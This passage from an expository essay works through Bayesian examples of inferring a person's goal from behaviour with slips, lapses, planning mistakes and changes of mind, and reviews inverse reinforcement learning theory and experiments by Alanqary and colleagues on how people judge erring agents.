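0.1 × 0.95³ × 0.5 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.037.

The likeliest stories with tea as the goal need at least three slips. He might, for instance, have planned correctly and then slipped three times in a row just after passing a sign that confirmed his route:

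0.9 × 0.95³ × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001.

Adding in the less likely explanations on both sides gives coffee a probability of over 0.99. Most of the change comes from the first two steps to the right, which raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.53 and then to 0.95. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the same kind of jump in one of their mazes, when the agent began to walk back for a key it had passed.

The turn is informative because the colleague knows that the sign there would correct a mistaken plan but would not change a correct one. Allowing for planning mistakes is not enough by itself to produce this result. If a man with a reversed plan could never notice the sign, the two-level model would also return to 0.5, because both goals would then require three slips. An observer who cannot see the sign, or doesn't know what it says, can infer less from the turn.

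The choice of model hardly matters when the detour is short. Suppose the sign stands after the first step, and the man goes left once and then right three times. The slips-only model gives coffee a probability of over 0.99, and the two-level model gives it 0.97. This may explain why Alanqary and colleagues found, to their surprise, that their Boltzmann model matched people's judgements well on short-sighted plans in Block Words. They suspect that those plans needed only one or two actions of backtracking, which the model could treat as noise.

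### A change of mind

He might also turn round at the sign because he wanted tea, read the word "coffee" and decided he would rather have that. We assume that the probability of such a change is 0.02, and that a man who changes his mind takes the right route to the new drink.

The two serious explanations now involve the same six steps, all taken as planned, so those factors cancel and leave a short comparison:

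- He wanted coffee, reversed his plan, noticed the sign and kept his goal: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.049.
- He wanted tea, planned correctly and changed his mind: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

The probability that coffee was his original goal is therefore about 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.018), or 0.73. Allowing for a small chance that he changed his mind has reduced the probability of coffee by more than a quarter. The reduction is this large because the other explanation, a planning mistake that somebody then corrects, is also unlikely, with a probability of only 0.05. If the chance of a change of mind were above about 0.053, tea would be the more likely original goal.

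The probability that he wants coffee *now* is still over 0.99, since he wants it under both explanations. The colleague can therefore ignore the difference between them when choosing which door to hold open for him. But it matters a good deal when deciding which drink to order for him next week, or whether he needs a better map.

An observer who allows for slips and changes of mind but not planning mistakes makes a worse error about the past. With the same 0.02, the inferred probability that he wanted coffee all along is about 0.007. The observer has no other likely explanation for a long detour followed by a turn, and so treats nearly every corrected plan as a new goal.

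In one of the mazes Baker and colleagues used with their changing-goal model, the agent walks the long way round a wall that has a gap in it, then turns towards goal B. An agent heading for B from the start should have gone through the gap, so under the model the goal was probably A or C at first and switched to B later. A planning mistake would also explain the path, if the agent wanted B throughout but didn't think of the gap. Participants did favour B less while the agent was going round the wall, but they had not yet seen the turn, so we would expect this under either explanation.

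Baker and colleagues' fitted rates for goal changes are also far higher than 0.02. The probability of a change after any one action was 0.25 in the version of the model that best matched judgements made as the agent moved, and 0.65 in the version that best matched judgements about the agent's earlier goals. At the sign in the corridor, those values would reduce the probability that coffee was the original goal to 0.14 and 0.03. Using them here would be wrong because the model had no planning mistakes, so goal changes had to account for some of the behaviour that planning mistakes would otherwise explain. Baker and colleagues say the second experiment may also have encouraged people to infer changes, partly because its question about earlier goals suggested that goals could change. Its instructions also told participants that scientists were unsure how the agents, described as aliens, decided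 where to go.

The chance of switching goals can also fall as the walk goes on. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which builds on the same observation that people switch goals midway, uses a probability of 1/(t + 1) for a switch at step t. If this is applied only at the sign, the chance of a switch after three steps is 0.25, and the probability that coffee was the original goal is again 0.14. If the sign stood after thirty steps, those figures would be about 0.03 and 0.62. A late turn would then be better evidence of a corrected mistake than an early one. Whether that is right depends on the person, who may be more committed to the tea after walking thirty steps towards it, or may just have had longer to think.

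### Lapses

Forgetting has to be treated separately because failing to do something doesn't suggest a rival goal in the way that a step to the left suggests the person wants tea. The question is often how much the person cared about what they forgot to do.

Suppose the man promised to bring a cup back for his colleague, and he returns without one because he forgot. The colleague wonders whether he cares about the promise, and begins at 0.5. If a man who cares forgets with probability 0.1 and one who does not care forgets with probability 0.3, then

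P(cares | forgot) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25.

If a caring agent and an indifferent one forget at the same rate, a lapse leaves belief in caring at 0.5. In general, a lapse multiplies the odds of caring by the ratio of the caring agent's forgetting rate to the indifferent agent's, which here is one third. The ratio would also be one third if the rates were 0.01 and 0.03, so a rare lapse can lower belief in caring as much as a common one. Remembering the cup is weaker evidence, raising that belief from 0.5 to 0.56 at the original rates and barely raising it at the lower ones.

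Each additional lapse lowers the colleague's belief further, provided the lapses are independent. Two would bring it down to 0.10 and three to below 0.04. But if he forgets three times because he slept badly all week, the lapses share a cause, and the colleague should count them as little more than one.

In practice the colleague sees only that the cup is missing and has to guess whether the man forgot. Suppose a man who cares always brings the cup if he remembers it, while a man who doesn't care fails to bring it half the times he remembers. The probability of no cup is then 0.1 for the man who cares and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 for the man who doesn't, so the colleague's belief that the man cares falls to 0.13. If the colleague then learns that he did forget, that belief rises to 0.25. If both kinds of men forgot at a rate of 0.1, it would fall to 0.15 and then return to 0.5. Forgetting is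 therefore a complete excuse only when people forget things they care about as often as things they don't.

People probably forget important intentions less often than unimportant ones, although the size of the difference is uncertain. Walter and Meier (2014), in *How important is importance for prospective memory?*, found that people typically remember important intentions better, though some studies showed no effect. In the field study by Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili (2022), *Prospective memories in the wild*, importance was the strongest predictor of whether people completed their intentions. But completion is a poor measure of memory. In the diaries collected by Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026) for *Why do we forget?*, students gave forgetting as the reason for only 54 of 565 unfulfilled intentions, while they had rescheduled or given a lower priority to 190. On those figures,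 an observer who knows only that someone left something undone should not start by assuming they forgot it.

### Error rates that depend on the goal

The rule for lapses applies to the other kinds of error too. The corridor example didn't show this because tea drinkers and coffee drinkers had the same chance of a reversed plan. Suppose instead that the office has just moved the coffee machine, so people who want coffee reverse their plans with probability 0.3, while the probability for people who want tea remains 0.1. After three steps left, we compare 0.3 for a mistaken coffee drinker with 0.9 for a tea drinker with a correct plan, and the probability of coffee settles at 0.25 instead of 0.10. Gunn and colleagues make the equivalent change to their Roman pots. If 80% of the contaminated pots are British, a long run of positive tests leads to a probability of 0.8 that the pot is British,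 instead of 0.5.

The colleague therefore has to know how often people make mistakes when trying to get each drink, rather than one overall rate. The rate will usually be higher for the less familiar or more difficult goal, so a person who seems to be heading for the easy goal may be trying and failing to reach the hard one.

### How far the results depend on the assumed rates

The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with the others held fixed. The middle columns assume the agent does not change its mind, while the last column allows for a change of mind with a probability of 0.02 unless otherwise stated.

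| Assumption changed | Coffee after three steps left | Coffee after the turn | Coffee as the original goal, if he may have changed his mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.73 |
| Slips: 0.01 | 0.10 | over 0.999 | 0.73 |
| Slips: 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Reversed plans: 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Reversed plans: 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Noticing the sign: 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
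| Change of mind: 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.33 |

The slip rate makes little difference to the two-level model unless it is very high, which helps because the available estimates are rough. The rate that fitted best in Alanqary and colleagues' full model, 0.05, was the lowest of the three they tried, so an even lower rate could fit better. The slip rate matters a great deal in the slips-only model. After three steps to the left, the probability of coffee is about one in a million if the slip rate is 0.01, and 0.015 if it is 0.20.

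After a long detour, the probability of coffee is close to the probability the colleague gives to a planning mistake, in this case a reversed plan. The behaviour up to that point cannot correct a bad guess about that rate. The turn at the sign can, but only if the colleague rules out a change of mind. It then raises the probability of coffee to 0.97, even when reversed plans are very rare. If a change of mind is possible, the answer depends on whether reversed plans or changes of mind are more common, and plausible rates can put the probability of coffee anywhere from 0.20 to 0.91.

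Assuming the wrong type of error can harm goal inference more than the errors themselves do. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulations where an observer inferred what an agent found rewarding. Rewards were harder to infer for some irrational agents than for others, but these differences were small compared with the harm from treating every agent as a Boltzmann agent. For example, a short-sighted agent on a grid goes to a reward at the bottom because it cannot see far enough ahead to find the one at the top. A Boltzmann agent would do that only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent mistakes the failure to look ahead for a preference.

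In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how closely a model of human error must match the true one. They measure the gap between the two models by KL divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. When actions vary continuously, they prove that for any set of observations and any gap, however small, the true model can be that close to the assumed one and the inferred reward still be badly wrong. But the proof relies on altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to occur in practice.

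Their encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average is over the situations the person meets, and c is a positive constant describing how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the reward. The bound requires, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again as that reward grows further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. When this condition holds, halving the gap in the model halves the bound on the error. In simulations with several human biases, and in an experiment with real people playing a lunar landing game, small gaps did not lead to large errors in the reward.

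The bound does not carry over directly to the corridor, because the goal there is one of two drinks and not a quantity that can be slightly wrong. The bound also measures the gap one situation at a time, so when errors persist, a model that predicts single steps fairly well can still be very wrong about a whole walk. If the two-level model is true and the man wants coffee, the KL divergence of the slips-only model is about 0.06 for his first step. If errors were independent, it would be about 0.18 over three steps, but it is 0.49 because a man who has planned wrongly keeps walking the wrong way.

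## When behaviour alone cannot separate an error from a different goal

The colleague in the corridor could weigh a planning mistake against a different goal because the example gave the error rates. Someone watching a stranger doesn't have those rates and may hope to infer them, along with the goal, from the stranger's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

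Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two unknown parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and slips, lapses, planning mistakes and false beliefs all belong to it. The observer sees only the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by assuming the whole policy is known, so the observer can predict every action.

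Even knowing an agent's full policy does not rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

### Three accounts of the same walk

Suppose the man in the corridor always goes left, to the tea. Three very different men would do this.

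| What he wants | How he plans | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Tea is worth 1, coffee 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Goes left |
| Tea is worth −1, coffee 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Goes left |
| Nothing is worth anything | Goes left whatever the rewards are | Goes left |

A man who wants to avoid tea but plans as if he wanted it behaves just like a man who wants tea and plans well. Any explanation of an agent's behaviour has a similar counterpart. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner treat each reward as its opposite, the behaviour stays the same.

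A colleague who wants to help the man has no safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the colleague does, some reward function that the man's behaviour cannot rule out makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

All three accounts in the table are close to the simplest possible by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, so the second and third men can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. The measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account's planner and reward function. Any program that produces a fitting account can also produce the policy, with a few extra lines that apply the planner to the reward function, so no fitting account can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer who has the policy also needs only a few extra lines to build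 each of the three accounts, so none of them is much more complex than the policy.

In its general form, the first account gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so nobody ever makes an error. Under the second account, every action is an error. Under the third, there is no goal to miss, so the concept of error doesn't apply.

A sensible account, in which people mostly pursue what they want and sometimes get it wrong, has to describe their biases in detail. For example, it would need to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, on mostly qualitative grounds, that this makes the sensible account more complex than the three above. Even if they are wrong, simplicity would not single out the sensible account, because the other three would be about as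 simple, and so would the sensible account with all its signs reversed.

The result depends on the programming language. The sensible account would easily be the simplest in a language where it takes a single character to write, but the language's designer would have had to decide in advance which account was sensible.

### Why more environments do not help

When the observer knows how the agent plans, watching it in new surroundings can reveal a lot about its goal. If someone swaps the tea and the coffee and the man now goes right, he was following the tea and had no special liking for the left. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. It cites a proof that an observer who knows how an agent plans can determine its rewards up to a constant by watching it in two environments,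 if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

If the planner is unknown, the swap rules out none of the three men. The man who avoids tea and gets everything backwards also goes right, and so does the man who wants nothing, if his planner contains an instruction for each arrangement of the drinks. That planner can stay simple even with many arrangements, because it can replace the separate instructions with one short rule, "go where the tea is". Testing the agent in another environment would add nothing for Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

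### Slips, choices and the freedom to explain anything

Suppose the woman with the house keys leaves them on the hook every weekday. She may want them and forget them every time, or she may not want them. An observer who can set a separate error rate and a separate reward for every situation can explain any action as either an error or a choice.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) describe a real case of this confusion in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. In an experiment on web links, some people clicked because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A system that treats every click as a preference would count their difficulty as interest and make their search more difficult.

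The same freedom also makes the types of error hard to tell apart. If the man in the corridor wanted coffee, his three steps left suggested a reversed plan only because slips in the example were rare and independent. If slips can come in runs, three in a row may be at least as likely as a reversed plan.

### What limits on error can restore

People often agree when they judge each other's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and is not having a good time. They think a full list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand.

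Suppose a colleague watches a man choose between tea on the left and coffee on the right for ten mornings. The man wants the same drink every day, never slips, and has a fixed but unknown chance of reversing his plan each morning. He goes left nine times and right once. A tea drinker who reverses one plan in ten would produce this record with the same probability as a coffee drinker who reverses nine in ten. If the colleague starts with equal belief in the two drinks and treats every reversal rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the probability of tea is still 0.5 after ten mornings, and would be 0.5 after a thousand.

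If the colleague assumes only that the man reverses his plan less than half the time, the probability of tea rises to 0.994, even though the colleague still doesn't know the rate. Models that limit an agent's planning budget rest on a stronger assumption of the same sort. Their agents sometimes err but don't always head away from the goal, which rules out a man who gets everything backwards.

### How wrong the error model can be

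No such assumption is exactly true of people, so an observer needs to know how inaccurate the assumption can be before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. One of their theorems covers an observer who uses the Boltzmann model for an agent that does not follow it. With unlimited data, the observer is guaranteed to infer a reward function with the same best actions as the true one if and only if the agent takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best actions most often.

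In the Boltzmann model, an agent takes better actions more often, so an observer who uses the model concludes that the most frequent action in each state is the best one, whatever the exact frequencies.

Rare slips satisfy the condition, but a planning mistake that someone makes nearly every time a particular situation comes up violates it. Lapses are harder to classify because they can affect more than one state. If the woman forgets her keys one morning in a hundred, she usually takes them when she is standing at the hook, and the observer correctly infers that she wants them. But the condition also applies to the state in which she is on the pavement and the keys are indoors. Suppose she only gets there by forgetting them, and then nearly always walks on. The observer wrongly infers that walking on is best. An error that rarely begins can therefore still violate the condition if it persists.

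This guarantee covers only the best actions. The observer is guaranteed to rank every possible policy correctly, including the poor ones, only if the Boltzmann model is right about everything except possibly the noise level. An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly rational has neither guarantee if the agent departs from that model at all.

False beliefs cause more trouble. An earlier paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. Suppose the agent's beliefs about how actions change the world differ slightly from the observer's. For a wide class of behavioural models, including the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward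 function then cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the agent's, however small the difference in beliefs. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts later rewards.

These results look much bleaker than the bound that Hong and colleagues proved, under which a small error in the model of the person leads to a small error in the reward. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small error. Hong and colleagues used squared error, and Skalse and Abate rightly object that, if all the rewards are tiny, this measure puts a reward function very close to its exact opposite. But Skalse and Abate's own theorems describe the worst case. One of them, on small changes in behaviour, depends on agents to whom almost nothing matters. Skalse and Abate accept that such agents are unlikely, and suggest that an observer who considers fewer reward functions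 might escape some of the other results. An observer with a slightly wrong error model therefore has no general guarantee, but may still often be right.

### Learning the errors and the rewards together

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly makes progress by holding one of the unknowns fixed. Rawat and Rust show why this is needed by counting the unknowns. In a world with ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, while by their formula the preferences, beliefs and discount rate behind it contain 321. Economists often address this by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, which excludes false beliefs as an explanation. Sometimes they can fix the reward instead. Professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, so researchers could use their serves to infer what they believed about where to aim. The successful attempts to separate types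 of error in records of human performance also rely on strong assumptions.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, also assumed known rewards. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then tried to infer each driver's tendencies from 125 drives. The estimates were fairly accurate for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers biased to overlook parked cars have a strong reason to pay attention to them, so their driving shows less of the bias.

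Banerjee and colleagues then took a driver who tended to overlook ice and tried to explain the driving as a mix of random noise and a liking for ice. The explanation fitted badly. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the best-fitting substitute drove more erratically and largely avoided one of them. Behaviour can therefore be evidence against a wrong explanation when the alternatives are limited. However, Banerjee and colleagues gave the substitute only a few ways to like ice, and they left inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

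In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who knows neither the user's bias nor the value of the options. The user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results, but the observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user fails to register one success in five. An option that succeeds half the time will then seem to succeed 40% of the time, and the user will treat it just as an unbiased user would treat one that succeeds 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that when a bias is fixed in this way, every sequence of choices has the same probability under both explanations, so an observer who starts out giving each explanation a 50% probability will still do so after seeing the choices.

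A more practical approach is to use a judgement about bias from another source. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. The method adjusts the assumed noise level in response to signs of bias, rather than keeping it fixed, and this improved the inferred rewards even when bias was detected imperfectly. The detector supplies a normative assumption, and letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said could be paternalistic, a risk discussed in the paper.

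### Evidence that can break a tie

The simplest extra evidence is the agent's own report. The colleague can ask the man which drink he wants. But speaking is an action too, and a man who gets everything backwards will name the wrong drink. To rely on the answer, the colleague has to assume that the man knows what he wants and says so honestly. That assumption is reasonable for tea and coffee, but less so for larger questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. A report can help a lot in identifying a planning mistake or a false belief, since the man can say that he thought the coffee was on the left. It helps less with a lapse if he has forgotten the intention altogether.

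The colleague could also correct a possible false belief and see whether the man turns round. After the man has taken three steps left, the probability that he wants coffee is 0.10. The colleague calls out that the coffee is on the right. Suppose a man who wants coffee then turns round with probability 0.9, while a man who wants tea turns round with probability 0.02 because he changes his mind. If he turns, the probability that he wants coffee rises to 0.83. If he walks on, it falls to 0.01. But if a man who wants coffee would take in the remark only half the time, walking on lowers the probability only to 0.05. The colleague must assume that the man hears and believes the correction, and that hearing about coffee doesn't make him want it. Researchers have also tried a belief-correction test on an AI model.

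Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker player, Alice, has the same structure. Alice calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is stronger, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. If she knew his cards, these two goals would lead her to act differently. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining how she reaches her decision, since a calculation based on the cards would support the first explanation and one based on Bob's manner would support the second. This requires knowing what the parts of her decision process represent.

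Some biases persist after correction, and Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who can make a chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against a preferred option, keeps choosing it. A long enough run of failures therefore distinguishes the two, provided the user was confident in the option to begin with. The test can't identify the user who overlooks one success in five, because that user registers failures as accurately as an unbiased user does.

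Repeated trials help when errors are independent and the goal stays the same, because correct actions then outnumber occasional slips. They help much less when the agent makes the same error every time, as Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter may.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume instead that the person's errors fade with practice. The observer can then treat the person's latest action in each situation as the best one, and over time this will lose little more reward than the person's own mistakes do. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this assumption alone cannot guarantee that the observer learns anything beyond the best action, such as how much the person prefers it to the others. If the person also chooses according to a Boltzmann model with a known noise level, the frequencies of the different actions eventually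 reveal the whole reward function, once the observer fixes the overall level of the rewards.

Errors do not always fade with practice. Biechy and colleagues prove that a user with confirmation bias has a nonzero chance of settling on an inferior option and choosing it forever. An observer who relies on practice to remove errors would then become increasingly confident of the wrong preference.

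## Experiments in which people watch an agent make errors

Alanqary and colleagues tested whether people allow for separate errors in goals, plans and actions when they judge a stranger's behaviour. They showed people animated agents that erred in different ways, asked what each agent wanted, and compared the answers with the inferences of several models. The full model allows for every kind of error in the animations, and each lesioned model leaves one kind out. The researchers also included the Boltzmann model for comparison.

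### A gem locked out of reach

The first experiment used Doors, Keys & Gems, the maze with three gems and single-use keys. Alanqary and colleagues designed 16 animations in four groups. In the control group, the agent made no errors. In another group, it planned so badly that it used up every key it could get and never reached its gem. In a third, it made slips, taking a few false steps and then correcting itself. In the last, it made a milder planning mistake: it set off without a key it needed and had to walk back for it.

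Twenty US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, watched the 16 animations in random order. Each animation paused at chosen points, and participants marked the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted. Marking two gems counted as giving each a probability of 0.5, and "I don't know" counted as giving all three equal probability. Participants earned points in proportion to the probability they gave the true goal, and a dollar for every ten points. The analysis excluded two people who failed comprehension questions or scored too few points, leaving 18.

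In one animation, the agent wants a red gem that lies behind two doors. It should collect two more keys first, but at step 8 it uses its only key on the first door, then walks to the second and is stuck. People inferred that the red gem was the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the agent would never reach it. The full model made the same inference at the same step. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of the red gem fell at step 8, because a Boltzmann agent would hardly ever strand itself short of the gem it wants. The probability of the yellow gem rose, because it was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

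Across all 16 animations, the full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 (95% interval about ±0.04). The other models all had lower correlations.

### "Paer" for "pear"

The second experiment used Block Words, where the agent builds a tower that spells a word from top to bottom. Participants knew the five possible words. The experiment again used 16 animations in four groups, one of them a control group without errors. In the goal-confusion group, the agent built a misspelled word before correcting it. In the planning-mistake group, it put a block on top of others it would need later. In the slip group, it dropped a block in the wrong place or picked up a block next to the one it meant to take.

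Alanqary and colleagues recruited 32 people and analysed the answers of 27, after similar exclusions with a threshold of 20 points. Each person saw ten of the animations, including at least two from each group, and judged the goal after every two actions.

In the paper's step-by-step example, the agent wants to spell "pear" but builds "paer". People identified "pear" at step 7, as soon as all four letters were in the tower, and were still confident at step 15, when the agent corrected the spelling. The full model also favoured "pear" from step 7 onwards. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer steps to reach from "paer". "Reap" is "paer" backwards, so the agent can build it in four moves by moving the blocks one at a time onto a new pile. Building "pear" takes six moves, because the agent has to take three blocks off the tower and put all three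 back.

The Boltzmann model did not always favour the wrong word, and was sometimes only slow to identify the right one. In a workshop version of the study, Alanqary and colleagues describe an agent that builds "cwoer" on its way to "cower". People recognised the word at step 9, whereas the Boltzmann model gave equal probability to "cower" and "power" until the last step of the correct spelling.

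The full model's correlation with people's judgements in Block Words was 0.86, give or take 0.02, and again the highest of any model.

### Results for each kind of error

The full model did not come first for every kind of error.

| Task | Error in the animation | Closest match to people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Planning mistake that puts the gem out of reach | Full model |
| Maze | Planning mistake followed by backtracking | Full model |
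| Maze | Slip | Boltzmann model and the model without planning mistakes, by a small margin |
| Block Words | Goal confusion | Full model |
| Block Words | Planning mistake | Simpler models, by a small margin |
| Block Words | Slip | Simpler models, by a small margin |

The maze results are the best evidence that people allow for more than one kind of error. The two models that did slightly better on slips did much worse on planning mistakes, and the model without slips did much worse on slips. An observer who expected only one of these errors would therefore have answered noticeably differently from the participants on some animations.

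In Block Words, models without goal confusion matched people poorly when the agent misspelled its word, so people seem to allow for something like a misspelling. But the Boltzmann model matched people well on the planning mistakes, which took only one or two actions to undo. Those animations cannot show whether people treated the error as a bad plan or as a couple of bad moves, because they would infer the same word either way.

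The lesioned model without slips did worst on every group in Block Words. Alanqary and colleagues take this as a sign that slips are important in this task, but part of the reason may be technical. The fitted search in Block Words has almost no randomness, so without slips the simulated agent can hardly do anything that its planner would not generate. The researchers wrote the sequences themselves, and the slip term would have accounted for any actions that differed from the planner's usual output. A model may therefore need a slip term even if the people watching never thought that the agent had slipped.

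### Small samples, fitted parameters and designed animations

The samples of 18 and 27 people are small, but the number of animations is a bigger concern. With 16 animations in four groups, each result for a single kind of error depends on about four animations. In Block Words, each animation had about 17 viewers on average. The 95% intervals come from resampling the human data, so they account for variation among people but not for the chance that four other slips, or four other misspellings, would have produced a different ranking of the models. The overall correlations also include the control animations, which contained no errors.

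Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's parameters to maximise its correlation with the same judgements they then used to compare the models. This favours models with more parameters, but the advantage seems to have been small, since the full model did better than its rivals across most of the settings tried. In the workshop version, the researchers fitted the parameters separately to every animation, assuming that people adjust their expectations to each individual they watch. Even with this extra flexibility, the full model's correlation rose only to 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 in Block Words.

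In the maze, the Boltzmann model fitted best at a setting of 0.125, the noisiest of the six tested. At that setting, a step in the wrong direction, which adds two moves to the route, is still about 78% as likely as a step in the right one. Nobody watching these agents would have thought they moved that randomly. The model probably needed that much noise to account for the agents' planning mistakes. A still noisier setting might have fitted better, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to the Boltzmann model. In Block Words its best setting was 2, which would make a step that adds two moves only about 2% as likely as the right one.

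The choice of animations limits the conclusions more than the fitting does. The researchers designed each sequence so that one of the kinds of error in their model would be the most likely explanation. None of the groups of animations was designed to show a lapse, a habit or a false belief, so the full model was never tested on an error it could not represent, as it would be with recordings of real people. The payment scheme rewarded participants for guessing the goal the designers had assigned, and the score threshold removed people who guessed it too rarely. Both may have made people look better at inferring goals despite errors, although the exclusions affected only seven people across the two experiments, and some of those had failed the comprehension questions.

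### Noticing an error and naming it

In the main task, participants judged the agent's goal and did not have to think about errors. Alanqary and colleagues also asked about errors directly and report the results in an appendix. After each of the last two animations, participants said whether the agent had made a mistake and, if so, described it. When there was no error, everyone correctly said so. When there was one, participants detected it 81% of the time in the maze and 70% of the time in Block Words, where some could not remember the details well enough to describe it. They correctly identified slips only 20% of the time, a figure that appears to refer to Block Words.

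These percentages must be based on few answers. The 27 people answered two questions each, which makes 54 answers, and if the four groups came up about equally often, only 13 or 14 of those answers concerned slips. A rate of 20% would then mean about three correct descriptions, with an uncertainty range of roughly 7% to 47%. Memory may also have affected the results, because the question came after the whole animation had finished. A person could have noticed a slip at the time and forgotten it by the end.

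Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal correctly without consciously recognising the error. That seems right, and it fits with evidence cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that 18-month-olds offer help to adults whose plans have failed. Nobody would expect children that young to say what kind of failure it was.

Alanqary and colleagues also conclude that people intuitively distinguish between errors in goals, plans and actions, but the evidence for this is much less direct. A model that separates these errors predicts people's goal judgements better than models that do not. People may be separating them too, without being able to report it, or they may be reaching the same answers by a simpler route. Someone watching the agent unlock the first door could infer that it is heading for the red gem without considering whether its plan was good. Someone looking at "paer" could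 pick the word on the list that looks most like it. Neither shortcut involves a belief about errors, and the experiments did not compare the full model with such shortcuts.

In a later Block Words study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess the agent's word without a list to choose from, so any English word of three to eight letters was possible. They measured how much people's guesses overlapped with those of two models, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that only completed the letters already in place, and did not account for planning, scored between 0.30 and 0.32. A model that also ruled out words if the agent's moves would have been a foolish way to spell them scored between 0.34 and 0.35. Guesses from two halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so neither model fully accounted for people's guesses. The difference between the models was clearest when the obvious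 completion didn't explain the agent's moves. These results suggest that people consider whether the agent is acting sensibly, but that completing the visible letters explains much of how they guess.

Researchers could test whether people distinguish kinds of error by asking questions whose answers depend on the kind of error. An observer who thinks the agent slipped should expect it to correct itself at once, whereas one who thinks it planned badly should expect it to continue to the end of its plan. Participants could predict the next few moves, or say whether the agent would do the same thing again in a new maze. These predictions could then be compared with the full model's. Agreement between them would be much better evidence than agreement about goals, and participants would not have to name the error.

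### A related experiment with unreachable goals

No other group appears to have repeated either experiment with new participants and the same kinds of error. In the closest test of one of the findings, *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) examined whether people will attribute a goal that the agent cannot achieve. They registered their plan in advance and analysed data from 95 of the 100 people they recruited. The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target square. On some maps, one of the two possible targets was impossible to reach.

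On the maps that tested the effect of actions, people slightly favoured the reachable target before the player made any informative move, giving it an average probability of 0.56. That probability fell to 0.24 if the player then moved towards the unreachable target and rose to 0.81 if the player moved towards the reachable one. After an informative move, whether the target was reachable hardly affected people's judgements. This agrees well with the result for the gem that the agent locks away, and it comes from a different puzzle, a larger sample and a separate group of researchers.

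Zhang and colleagues also found that people's judgements were closest to those of a model whose player plans only a little way ahead at a time, as the agent in the full model does. A model that planned the whole route in advance did substantially worse, though it was bound to do badly on some maps because it always ranks reachable targets above unreachable ones.

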